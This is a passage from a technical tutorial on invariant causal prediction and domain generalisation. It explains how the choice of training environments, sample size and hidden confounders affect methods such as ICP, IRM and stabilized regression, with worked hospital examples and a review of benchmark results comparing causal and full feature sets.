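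If body mass index (BMI) causes the disease and the distribution of BMI shifts, the chance of disease given both the ECG and BMI stays the same, but the chance given the ECG alone generally changes. In one simulation, 40% of the training population had a binary characteristic, and a high biomarker level indicated disease in people without the characteristic and health in people with it. The model that used only the biomarker did worse than random guessing once more than 80% of the population had the characteristic, while the model that used both matched the best possible performance at every percentage. A method that makes the representation of the biomarker independent of the characteristic was not robust either. In a second simulation, where the characteristic added little information, all the models did about equally well.

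The advice reverses if the characteristic is associated with the disease only through a third factor and that association shifts. Including the characteristic can then make predictions less robust than ignoring it, and Blaas and colleagues recommend invariant learning for this case. An analyst can't tell which case she is in from a single hospital's training data. She has to know whether body mass index causes the disease or obtain data from the target domain, which Blaas and colleagues' diagnostic procedure for ECG models requires.

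## Choosing the environments, and how a bad choice shows

An invariance method can reject a feature only if its relationship to the target differs between the training environments. The choice of environments therefore limits what the method can find, and a bad choice can lead it to keep an effect, such as the cough, and drop a cause, such as smoking. Most bad choices leave signs that an analyst can look for before selecting features.

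### Where environments come from

| Source | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sites, such as hospitals | Effects of different patients, equipment and record-keeping | Effects of anything the sites share, such as a national guideline |
| Time periods | Gradual drift and sudden changes of practice | Which of several simultaneous changes was responsible |
| Experimental conditions | Effects of disturbing a known variable | Effects of disturbing variables that nobody manipulated |
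| A recorded attribute, such as region | Instability that goes along with the attribute | Instability unrelated to the attribute |
| Artificial transformations, such as rotating an image | Reliance on whatever the transformation changes | Reliance on anything the designer did not think to change |
| An algorithm that groups the records | Differences that fit the algorithm's built-in assumptions | Which features are stable, unless those assumptions hold |

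### Environments that are too alike

Suppose the symptom in the earlier model of a risk factor, a disease and a symptom responds to the disease with strength $s = 1$ in one training hospital and $s = 1.1$ in the other. A regression on both features gives the risk factor a weight of $1/(1+s^2)$ and the symptom a weight of $s/(1+s^2)$. The weights are 0.50 and 0.50 in the first hospital, and 0.45 and 0.50 in the second. The analyst would need about 2,600 patients from each hospital for the difference in the risk factor's weight to reach twice its standard error. With fewer, the pair of features will often pass the test. If the symptom responds in reverse in a new hospital ($s = -1$), the two-feature regression's error is about 3.5, compared with 1 for a regression on the risk factor alone.

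Only the risk factor's weight changes across environments, although only the symptom's mechanism differs. An analyst who dropped the feature with the least stable coefficient would wrongly drop the risk factor.

Adding more hospitals of the same kind hardly helps. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, consider a feature that differs from a yes-or-no target in a small share of cases in every training environment. A classifier that uses only this feature has an error rate equal to that share, so an error of 1% or 2% in training becomes 98% if the relationship reverses. They construct such cases for any finite number of training environments. Their paper is about an objective that rewards well-separated classes, but the example's arithmetic does not depend on that objective.

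The sign of environments that are too alike is that nearly every feature set passes, including the empty one.

### Environments that differ only in their patients

In the earlier example, patients' age and smoking differ between hospitals, but all the hospitals record coughs the same way. This is pure covariate shift, and the full feature set is already invariant. Knowing the hospital's name does not improve a model that already uses all the features.

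If ICP leaves out the cough here, that doesn't show the cough is unstable. An analyst who expects record-keeping to change needs training data from a hospital where record-keeping is already different.

### Splits that depend on the target

Suppose the analyst uses hospital wards as environments, and patients go to intensive care if their disease is more severe than average. In the same model, with $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, the true slope of the disease on the risk factor is 1, but the regression slope within each ward is 0.53, and the two wards' intercepts differ by 1.65. Patients with the same value of the risk factor therefore have different expected severity depending on their ward, so the true cause fails the invariance test.

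Splitting patients into two environments by whether their symptom score is positive is even more misleading. The score determines the environment, so the symptom passes both alone and together with the risk factor. The risk factor alone and the empty set both fail. With enough data, ICP would keep the only feature common to both passing sets, the symptom, and report it as a cause of the disease.

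The same problem affects any environments that the analyst computes from the features, because the full feature set then passes the invariance test automatically. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds some of its environments this way, by clustering records with similar feature values. These clusters therefore cannot test the method's assumption of pure covariate shift.

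*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for choosing a recorded attribute on which to base environments. The attribute should be neither a cause nor an effect of the target, and should add no information about the target once the invariant features are known. In a task that classifies land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the new domain, accuracy was 66.1% with environments based on location, 62.5% with environments based on climate, and 58.3% with ordinary training. Lin and her colleagues attribute the difference between location and climate to the information that climate itself carries about land cover. Breaking the rule reduced the benefit here but didn't remove it.

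Splitting the data by the target typically leaves no feature set that passes the invariance test, and the resulting groups barely overlap in the target. Splitting by one of the target's effects leaves only passing sets that contain that effect. But the lack of a passing set may also mean that the disease's mechanism differs between hospitals. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, address that case by separating the target's conditional distribution into a part that is the same in every environment and a part that does not depend on the label. Their method needs unlabelled features from a new environment, as well as labelled training data, to make predictions there.

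### Merging too much or splitting too finely

Suppose staff record a cough for 90% of ill patients in hospitals A and C, but only 50% in B and D. The analyst combines A with B as "north" and C with D as "south". If the hospitals are the same size, the rate is 70% in both regions and the cough looks stable. This mistake shows up as model weights that differ between hospitals within a region.

The opposite mistake is to create so many environments that each has too few records. In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin and colleagues took 50,000 images of coloured digits from two environments and split them into more and more groups. With 1,024 groups, or about 49 images each, IRM's accuracy in the new environment was 50.4% and VREx's was 51.7%, while guessing would give about 50%.

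With too many groups, the method selects features according to sampling noise. Dividing $n$ records equally among $T$ groups gives each group's estimated loss an error variance proportional to $T/n$. Summed over all the groups, this noise grows with $T^2$, while the real instability of a bad feature grows only with $T$.

To avoid estimating a separate relationship for each group, Lin and colleagues train two models to predict the time of a record, one from its features and the other from its features and the target. If the features are invariant, adding the target should not improve the prediction. This method reached 67.2% on the same 1,024 groups. Cao and colleagues instead merge the smallest group with its nearest neighbour until every group reaches a minimum size. Merging reduces noise but can hide differences like the one the analyst hid by combining hospitals A and B.

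### How many environments are enough

For IRM, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, gave an exact answer in a linear model with unlimited data. The target has two classes, and $d_e$ of the underlying features have class averages that vary between environments. Given $E$ training environments in general position, the best solution to IRM's objective uses only the invariant features if and only if

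$$E > d_e.$$

Suppose, for example, that cough and fever scores both have a variance of 1 within each class. Ill patients average 2 for cough and 1 for fever in hospital A, and 1 and 2 in hospital B. Healthy patients have the negatives of these averages. Both scores are unstable, but their sum averages 3 among the ill and $-3$ among the healthy in both hospitals. The same classifier on the sum is optimal in both, so the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. Adding a third hospital where both scores average 1 among the ill and $-1$ among the healthy would rule out the sum and every other combination of the two scores.

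With $E$ environments, a misleading combination has to satisfy $E$ equations using $d_e$ weights, where $d_e$ is the number of unstable features. This is generally possible when $E \le d_e$. With 5 invariant and 20 unstable features, the analysis by Rosenfeld et al. therefore requires 21 environments, while the earlier one by Arjovsky et al. implies 25. Few medical datasets would include even 21 environments.

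Selecting whole columns needs fewer environments, because the method cannot blend features before it tests them. The best weights on the two separate scores are 4 and 2 in hospital A but 2 and 4 in hospital B, so with enough data from just these two hospitals, a test rejects the pair. For feature selection, having many environments matters less than having each unstable feature disturbed in at least one of them.

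For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues found no comparable threshold. They constructed a predictor whose IRM penalty is nearly zero and which behaves like the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data. In environments far enough from the training environments, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and it is almost always wrong if the unstable relationships reverse. The guarantee holds only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ordinary training would work too.

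Later work has also moved away from counting environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* studies a model with two binary features in which any two different environments are enough, in principle, to identify every invariant predictor. The practical version of IRM still selected a non-invariant predictor, and adding any number of environments from a certain range did not change this. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) call domains sufficiently diverse if together they contain every possible combination of causal and unstable factors. They point out that nobody can verify this condition with only a few domains.

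### Shifts that no training environment contained

The training hospitals may differ in many ways but not in the one feature that changes in the new hospital. Julia Kostin, Nicola Gnecco and Fanny Yang analyse this problem in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. In their linear model, each environment adds a shift to the features, and the target depends on the features through fixed coefficients. Hidden confounders may exist, but the environments cannot shift them or the target directly.

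The training data then determine the coefficients only in the directions in which some environment shifted the features. In the other directions, many values fit the data equally well. Kostin and her co-authors calculate the worst error over all these values and over all shifts up to a stated size:

$$\gamma'\,\big(C_u + \lVert b_u \rVert\big)^2 + \text{worst error under the familiar shifts}.$$

Here $\gamma'$ is the largest squared size of an unfamiliar shift, $C_u$ is the largest possible size of the undetermined coefficients, and $b_u$ contains the model's own weights in the unfamiliar directions. An unfamiliar shift can move the target by up to $C_u$ times the shift's size and the prediction by $\lVert b_u \rVert$ times that size, and in the worst case they move in opposite directions.

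For example, suppose no training hospital differs in how it records the symptom. The model gives the symptom a weight of 0.5, the analyst allows for a true coefficient of up to 0.5 in either direction, and scores in the new hospital may be off by up to 2. This shift can add up to $4 \times (0.5+0.5)^2 = 4$ to the error. If the model gave the symptom no weight, the shift could add at most $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$. The symptom's true effect on the disease is zero, but the analyst cannot learn this from the training data and so cannot rule out the remaining 1.

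A guarantee is therefore still possible, but the best guaranteed error grows in proportion to $\gamma'$ once the unfamiliar shifts are large. For such shifts, the best predictor gives no weight to the unfamiliar directions. For smaller unfamiliar shifts, it gives those directions some weight, and as the shifts shrink to zero it approaches the predictor that is best for the familiar shifts alone. The analyst must set limits on both the shift and the undetermined coefficients, because without a limit on the coefficients the worst-case error can be infinite.

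Kostin and her co-authors tested this on gene-expression data. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of three others, and trained on untreated cells plus cells with one of those three genes disabled. When the test cells had the same gene disabled, anchor regression and a related method did best. When some test cells had a different gene disabled, these methods lost their advantage, and a predictor that allowed for unfamiliar shifts generalised better. So the ranking of methods on a benchmark depends on whether its test shifts resemble its training shifts.

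### When an algorithm infers the environments

If nobody recorded which environment a patient came from, an algorithm can try to infer it. *ZIN* (Lin et al.) proves that features and targets alone are not enough. In its example, two binary features predict a binary target across two hidden environments of equal size. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the target.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
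|---|---|---|
| Explanation A, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Explanation A, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Explanation B, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation B, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either explanation, pooled data | 75% | 85% |

In explanation A the first feature is invariant, and in explanation B the second is. Within each environment, the features are independent given the target, so the pooled data have the same joint distribution in both cases. No algorithm can use those data to tell the two explanations apart, however many records it has. By the general theorem, any data distribution that arises from a model of this kind also arises from another model with different invariant features.

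Algorithms that infer environments must therefore rely on a further assumption. EIIL first trains an ordinary model, then looks for groups in which its predictions behave differently. This works if the ordinary model has learned mainly the unstable feature. On digits where shape was stable and colour was not, EIIL reached 67.2% accuracy in the new environment. When Lin and colleagues made colour the stable feature, its accuracy fell to 17.8%. IRM, which received the true environment labels, scored 66.4% in the first test and 84.7% in the second.

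ZIN uses extra recorded attributes, such as time or place, to find the split of the data that makes the model's features appear least stable. For this to work, the causes must stay stable under every split on the attributes, and every unstable feature must change under at least one. In one test, the task was to recognise smiles in photographs of faces, and gender was misleadingly associated with smiling in the training data. With one extra attribute, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as ordinary training. With seven attributes it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender.

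More recent methods try to avoid fixed environments. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, note that choosing good environments requires already knowing which relationships are unreliable, which the environments were supposed to reveal. They learn a distribution over transformations of the data, such as rotations of an image, together with the predictor. Their guarantee covers new distributions over these transformations that are close to the learned one. For a loss between 0 and 1, it adds $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ to the error bound, where $\rho$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence allowed from the learned distribution. At $\rho = 0.02$ the addition is 0.1, but at $\rho = 2$ it is 1, the maximum loss, so the bound is useless.

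Another concern is that training lowers the loss by adjusting both the predictor and the distribution of environments, so the distribution can drift towards easy environments. Only a term that keeps it near a preset starting point counteracts this. ZIN instead searches for the most damaging split.

*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns records to environments without knowing how many environments there are. The impossibility result still applies to all of these methods. They replace environment labels with assumptions about attributes, transformations or the form of the model, and the analyst has to judge whether those assumptions suit her data.

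### Checks to run before selecting features

1. Write down how each record got its environment label. If the target or one of its effects could have influenced the label, choose another split.
2. Count the records in each environment, and compare the distribution of the target across environments. Different disease rates are no problem in themselves, but groups that hardly overlap suggest a split on the target.
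3. Measure how much each feature differs between environments. Cao and colleagues require at least one feature to carry 0.05 nats of information about the environment label (a nat is about 1.44 bits). That threshold is their own choice, and all four of their datasets exceeded it at least sevenfold. It is more useful to list the features that hardly differ and ask which of them could change in the new hospital.
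4. Fit one model on all features and another whose intercept and weights may differ between environments, then compare their errors on fresh records from the same environments. If the second model is no better, the training data contain no detectable concept shift. If only its intercepts differ, suspect the split or a change in the target's mechanism.
5. Repeat the comparison within each environment, using a finer label such as the ward or the year. A clear improvement suggests that the environment combines settings that the analyst should separate.
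6. Compare the new hospital's unlabelled features with the training data. A large shift in a direction that no training environment covered weakens any guarantee, although a change in how the features relate to the disease may leave no trace here.
7. Add an artificial symptom whose link to the target varies between environments by a realistic amount, and run the selection on this copy of the data. If the method keeps the artificial symptom, it would probably also keep a real one that is equally unstable.

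As a shortcut for the fourth check, Cao and colleagues compare how much information the environment label gives about the target with how much it gives about an ordinary pooled model's predictions, and treat a difference near zero as reassuring. This comparison can miss even a complete reversal in how a feature relates to the target. Suppose a symptom rises with the disease in one hospital and falls with it equally strongly in another of the same size, and the patients are otherwise alike. The hospital's name then gives no information about either the disease or the pooled model's predictions, so the difference is zero. Letting the model's weights vary between hospitals would expose the reversal.

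## Testing for invariance and reading the result

Once the analyst has chosen her environments, she can test which feature sets are invariant across them. ICP does this in four steps:

1. Take a set of features and regress the target on it.
2. Test whether the regression and its errors (the residuals) match across environments.
3. Repeat this for every possible set, including the empty one, and keep the sets that pass.
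4. Return the features that all the passing sets have in common.

For the second step, Peters and colleagues offer two tests for linear models. Method I predicts the target in each hospital with a regression fitted to the other hospitals, and rejects the set if the prediction errors are larger than chance would explain. Method II fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between hospitals. It is faster and easier to extend to nonlinear models but, like the shortcut by Cao and colleagues, it misses a complete reversal of the relationship between a symptom and the disease, which Method I would detect. In that case, the pooled slope is zero and the residuals have the same mean and variance in both hospitals, so the symptom passes Method II however many patients there are.

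Comparing only the slopes is not enough either. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give an example in which an effect of the target responds to it with strength 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other. Regressing the target on this effect gives a slope of 0.4 in both environments, so a test of slopes would accept the effect as invariant. The residual variance is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, so a test that also compared residual variances would reject it.

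### Why the guarantee holds

Let $S^*$ be the set of true parents and $\hat S$ the set that ICP returns. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \;\ge\; P(S^* \text{ passes}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

If the true set passes, it contains every feature in the intersection. Only the test of the true set has to be correct, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for testing thousands of other sets.

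Bühlmann points out that the theorem does not guarantee power, or the ability to find the causes. Peters and his co-authors prove that in a linear Gaussian model with enough data, ICP finds all the target's parents if the experiments include a separate intervention on each feature. In some causal graphs, a single intervention is enough if it acts on the parent that comes last in the causal order. Interventions on effects of the target only rule out those effects as causes.

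In 100 simulated scenarios with 1,000 datasets each, ICP's rate of false selections stayed within the intended 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some scenarios. ICP was best at recovering the exact set of parents in 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which infers causal directions from non-Gaussian noise.

### When the common features predict poorly

Suppose smoking leaves tar in the lungs, and tar and age both make a lung disease more severe. Let $X_1$ be the amount of tar, $X_2$ the number of cigarettes and $X_3$ age, all in standardised units:

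$$X_1 = X_2 + u, \qquad Y = X_1 + X_3 + \varepsilon.$$

The noise $u$ has variance 0.25, and $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. Within each hospital, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent, each with variance 1. The four training hospitals are the same size, and each has a different combination of average cigarettes (0 or 2) and average age (0 or 2).

With enough data, $\{X_1, X_3\}$ passes because it contains the parents. The set $\{X_2, X_3\}$ also passes because cigarettes produce tar in the same way everywhere. All three features together pass too, and every other set fails. The intersection of the passing sets is $\{X_3\}$, which contains only age.

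| Features used | Passes the test | Error in training hospitals | Error in a new hospital where $X_2$ averages 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar and age | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Cigarettes and age | Yes | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Age alone | No | 3.25 | 11.25 |

Age is the only feature that can be identified as a cause from the data, since the other cause could be either tar or cigarettes. The result is correct as a list of confirmed causes, but it is a poor prediction model and is not invariant, because it leaves out everything related to smoking. An intersection of invariant sets need not be invariant. An analyst who wants predictions is better off using one of the sets that passed, or combining several.

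### Empty results and long lists

ICP can return nothing for two reasons. The first is that no set passes the test. This can happen when the split depends on the target or the mechanism differs between hospitals, as described above, but also when a hidden confounder has shifted or the model has the wrong form. With very large samples, a trivial difference is enough to reject every set.

In the second case, some sets pass but share no feature. The empty set may be among them, either because the environments are too alike or because effects cancel. In an example by Peters and his co-authors, $Y = X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon_Y$ and $X_3 = -X_2 + \varepsilon_3$, so $X_2$ has a direct effect of $+1$ on the target and an indirect effect of $-1$. Fixing $X_2$ at zero therefore leaves the target's distribution unchanged, even though $X_2$ is one of its causes. The analyst should look at the list of passing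 sets before concluding that no feature is stable.

More often, many sets pass. Peters and his co-authors studied 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools and asked which of 13 attributes cause a pupil to get a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments, those who lived less than ten miles from a four-year college and those who lived further away. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed.

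ICP also gives a confidence interval for each coefficient, which covers the intervals from all the passing sets. A set that omits a feature contributes a coefficient of zero. Only two of the 90% intervals excluded zero, those for the pupil's test score and for having a father without a college degree, so every passing set must contain both features. Of the 2,048 possible sets that contain both, 1,565 passed, or about three quarters, so the data give little basis for choosing among the other 11 attributes. The test results give a forecaster no reason to prefer any one of the 1,565 candidate models.

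### Hidden variables and changes to the target

An unmeasured parent does not affect the guarantee if it is independent of the measured parents and has the same distribution in every environment, because it then only adds to the noise.

A hidden confounder is harder to handle, because a regression on the true parents no longer gives their causal coefficients. Peters and his co-authors propose a weaker test. A set of features passes if some coefficients $\gamma$ give $Y - X\gamma$ the same distribution in every environment, even if this remainder is correlated with the features. The true coefficients meet this condition as long as the environments do not affect the confounder, so the guarantee still holds. But the analyst has to search for $\gamma$, and the time a grid search takes grows exponentially with the number of features. In the earlier example of alcohol and liver disease, even the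 weaker test would reject the true cause, because the confounder, district wealth, differs between hospitals.

If the analyst runs ordinary ICP despite a hidden confounder, the set of true parents will often fail the invariance test. If all other sets fail too, ICP returns no features, so it produces no false positives. If another set passes, the result may contain features that are not parents. Peters and his co-authors prove that, under certain conditions, the result still contains only ancestors of the target (its direct or indirect causes).

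For example, suppose having more tobacco shops nearby leads people to smoke more, smoking causes lung disease, and unrecorded stress increases both smoking and the disease. The hospitals differ only in the number of shops. Smoking alone fails the test because, among equally heavy smokers, those with few shops nearby tend to be under more stress and so have worse disease. The number of shops passes, both alone and together with smoking. ICP therefore returns the number of shops, an indirect cause, and omits smoking, the direct cause.

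This result does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose $X_1$ is the number of shops, $H$ is stress, smoking is $X_2 = X_1 + H + u$, and the disease is $Y = X_2 + H + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$, $H$, $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent with variance 1. Predicting the disease from the number of shops alone gives a mean squared error of 6, while using both features gives 1.5.

The proof takes any passing set and removes the features that are not ancestors of the target, starting with those furthest downstream. The set still passes after each removal, so some passing set contains only ancestors, and therefore so does the intersection of all passing sets. The proof assumes unlimited data and faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it, not because effects happen to cancel. It also assumes that no variable in the model influences the environment label.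 Splitting patients by symptom score violates this assumption, which is why ICP selected the symptom as a cause in the earlier example.

If the environments act directly on the target, faithfulness implies that no set passes. An analyst who suspects that a few hospitals treat the disease differently can relax the test. For instance, if she suspects at most one of ten hospitals, she can accept a set that is invariant across at least nine of them. More sets will then pass, so ICP will identify fewer causes.

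Because violations were likely in the yeast data, Peters and his co-authors made no claim about a gene unless at least one feature set had a p-value above 0.1, which indicates that the model fits reasonably well. This rule produced the eight pairs mentioned earlier, six of them true. When they lowered the threshold to 0.01, ICP reported 21 pairs, nine of them true. There is thus reason to distrust the whole result if even the best-fitting set barely passes.

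ICP also assumes that the causes appear as separate columns in the data. Bing and colleagues prove that invariance alone cannot recover the causes if the measurements are unknown transformations of them. The most robust predictor from those measurements is still unique, so this limitation matters more for explaining the disease than for predicting it.

### Small differences in large samples

The relationship between a feature and a disease is rarely exactly the same in two hospitals. Suppose the slope is 1.00 in one hospital and 1.05 in another, and the feature and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. With $n$ patients in each hospital, the difference between the estimated slopes has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. With 1,000 patients each, the true difference is about 1.1 standard errors, so the feature will usually pass a test that compares the slopes directly. With 100,000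 patients each, it is about 11 standard errors, so the feature fails.

The difference in slopes increases the error by the same amount in both cases. The pooled slope of 1.025 is off by 0.025 in each hospital, which adds $0.025^2 \approx 0.0006$ to an error of 1. If this is the only feature, rejecting it increases the error far more. With 100,000 patients in each hospital, the empty set also fails the test, because the target's variance is 2.00 in one hospital and 2.10 in the other. No set passes, and a model that predicts the average for everybody has an error of 2.05.

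A small sample can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the slopes are 1.0 and 0.5, with 25 patients in each hospital. The difference is ten times as large as before but only 1.8 standard errors, so the feature passes the test more often than not. The pooled slope of 0.75 adds 0.0625 to the error in each hospital, a hundred times as much as in the case where the feature failed. If the feature is unrelated to the disease in a new hospital, the model's error there is 1.56, compared with 1 without the feature.

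| Difference between slopes | Increase in error from using the pooled slope | Patients per hospital for a 50% chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 3,100 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 770 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 31 |

The test measures whether the data are sufficient to detect a difference, which depends on the sample size as much as on the size of the difference. It also depends on which test is used. The table assumes a direct comparison of slopes at the 5% level. Method I is much less sensitive because it adds up the prediction errors of all the patients, and the noise in that total makes a change in one slope hard to detect. It needs several hundred patients per hospital for a 50% chance of detecting a slope difference of 0.5. In this example, Method II has no power at any sample size, for the same reason that it missed the reversal.

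### Testing the size of the change

The analyst can ask whether two slopes differ by enough to matter, rather than whether they differ at all. In the example, a difference of $\delta$ between the slopes adds $\delta^2/4$ to the pooled model's error. If she accepts an increase of 0.01, or 1% of the error, she can tolerate a difference of up to 0.2. For several features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in two equally large hospitals, the increase is $\tfrac14\,\delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta$, where $\delta$ is the vector of differences between the hospitals' slopes.

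She then compares a 95% confidence interval for the difference with her tolerance. If the estimates equal the true values, the interval in the first example with 100,000 patients per hospital runs from 0.04 to 0.06, well within the tolerance, so she can keep the feature. In the example with 25 patients, the interval runs from about $-0.05$ to 1.05, which is compatible with both no change and a very large change, so she needs more data or another reason to trust the feature.

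How she should treat these undecided sets depends on her purpose. If she is looking for causes, she should keep a set unless the data show a difference above the tolerance. The argument for ICP's guarantee then still works, even if the parents are only approximately invariant, but more sets pass, so the intersection may be smaller. If she wants to predict, she may prefer to keep a set only when the whole interval lies within the tolerance. This protects her against the unstable feature in the small sample, but she loses the guarantee, because a small sample could also exclude the true parents.

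A tolerance limits only the effect of differences among the training hospitals. The calculation does not rule out a slope of 1.5 at a new hospital.

### Averaging over stable sets

Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, replace ICP's intersection with an average. Their method, stabilized regression, fits a separate model $\hat f_S$ to each feature set $S$ and combines the models:

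$$\hat f(X) = \sum_S w_S\, \hat f_S(X_S).$$

Each set gets a score for stability and another for predictive accuracy. Sets that reach the cutoffs for both scores get equal weight, and the rest get zero. In the example with tar, cigarettes and age, a strict accuracy cutoff would leave the two sets that contain both tar and age. Averaging their predictions gives an error of about 1, whereas the model based on the intersection has an error of 3.25 even in the training hospitals. Averaging also makes the prediction depend less on whether any one set narrowly passed or failed.

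With enough data, the method aims for what Pfister and colleagues call the stable blanket. This set contains the target's parents, any effects of the target that the environments do not disturb directly or through another effect, and the other parents of those effects. It gives the lowest average error among the sets whose relationship to the target stays the same. Like any rule that keeps stable effects, the method relies on those effects remaining stable in the new hospital.

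Ordinary regression also gives less weight to unstable predictors if the training environments differ strongly. In one of Pfister and colleagues' examples, the symptom score equals disease severity plus noise and an offset that varies between environments with variance $V$. The pooled regression gives the symptom a weight of $1/(2+V)$, which is 0.5 if the offset never changes and 0.1 if $V = 8$. They therefore expect stabilized regression to be most useful when the new environment differs more from the training environments than those differ from each other.

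They applied the method to 315 measurements of 3,939 proteins in mice on low-fat or high-fat diets, with diet as the environment and a protein involved in making cholesterol as the target. Many of the proteins it selected most consistently were in the known cholesterol pathway or a neighbouring one. This result supports using the method to generate biological hypotheses more directly than it supports using it for prediction in new environments.

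Stabilized regression can still be sensitive to sample size. The stability score that Pfister and colleagues suggest is an approximate hypothesis test, so it can reject a harmless set of predictors when the sample is large and accept a bad one when the sample is small. Their framework allows other scores, so an analyst could instead use the estimated increase in error.

### The cost of searching all subsets

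In principle, both methods consider every subset of the features, and each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. At a thousand tests per second, 13 features take about eight seconds, 30 take 12 days and 50 take more than 35,000 years.

ICP can stop early if the sets that have passed have no feature in common, because their intersection is then empty. When it starts with the smallest sets, it can stop after the first test if the empty set passes. If the result is not empty, ICP has to go through all the sets.

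The analyst can also limit the search by assuming that at most $s$ of the $p$ features are parents, which reduces the number of sets to roughly $p^s$. Or she can first use an ordinary regression method on the pooled data to select a shorter list of candidates. If that list contains all the parents with probability at least $1-\alpha$, ICP's guarantee weakens only from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$. Peters and his co-authors did both with the yeast data, preselecting ten candidates for each gene and testing only the 176 sets of at most three. Both shortcuts require additional assumptions. If a parent's effect cancels out in the pooled regression, the preselection may drop it, and ICP will never test the true set.

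Gu and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can replace the search in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even for linear models with only two environments, and with all variances and covariances known exactly, it is NP-hard to decide whether any feature set has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. Their proof turns a standard logic problem, whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a given formula, into a regression problem in which each satisfying assignment corresponds to an invariant set. A fast way to find invariant sets would therefore also solve the logic problem quickly.

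The problem remains hard, in a slightly weaker sense, when the data identify a best invariant set. It also remains hard if the analyst requires the whole distribution of the errors to match, if each feature is correlated with only a few others, or if all the unstable sets are clearly unstable. Choosing a small set of predictive features is also hard, but the lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients, is fast and predicts reasonably well. Gu and colleagues state that no comparable shortcut exists for invariance without further assumptions, and propose a penalty that is fast under some conditions.

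The theorem is about the worst case, so an analyst with 15 candidate features can still test all 32,768 sets. With hundreds of features, she needs an assumption about which sets are worth testing, and the result depends on that assumption as well as on the invariance test.

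## Comparing invariant or causal features with all features on real data

An analyst can shorten the search by asking an expert to list the causes of the disease and building a model on those alone. Nastl and Hardt tested this approach on 16 real datasets in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) and found none on which it beat using every available feature.

Earlier comparisons had mostly varied the training method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven multi-domain datasets. When carefully implemented, ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data, did as well as any method designed for new domains. Nastl and Hardt asked instead whether the choice of features matters.

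### The 16 tasks and the lists of features

Each task is a yes-or-no prediction from a table of data on health, employment, education, social benefits or politics. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data. The models train on one or more domains and then face a domain they have never seen. Six of the tasks show the range:

| Task | New domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
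|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a presidential election | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Answering an exercise correctly (ASSISTments) | Other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

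Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by reading published research and consulting a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The arguably causal set adds features that both affect the target and are affected by it, and features whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain. They labeled features anti-causal by the same strict standard, with the direction reversed.

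For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people also change how they live after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

On every feature set they trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and methods built for robustness. In the eight tasks with at least two training domains, they could also use methods that compare domains, including IRM and VREx. That made 23 methods for those eight tasks and 12 for the other eight. With three feature sets and 50 settings per method, the main comparison took

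$$3 \times 50 \times (8 \times 23 + 8 \times 12) = 42{,}000$$

models. They trained about 468,000 more for additional experiments and robustness checks. They chose each method's settings by its accuracy on held-out records from the training domains, so the new domain played no part in the choice.

### Accuracy with all features and with the causes alone

In all 16 tasks, up to error bars, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new domain, and the arguably causal features beat the strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, models with only the strictly causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

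The causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, the models with all features lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than the models with causal features. The causal features had a smaller shift gap only for death in hospital, where the model always predicted the majority outcome. The accuracy of a constant prediction changes only with how common the outcome is, so a small shift gap there does not show that the model is robust.

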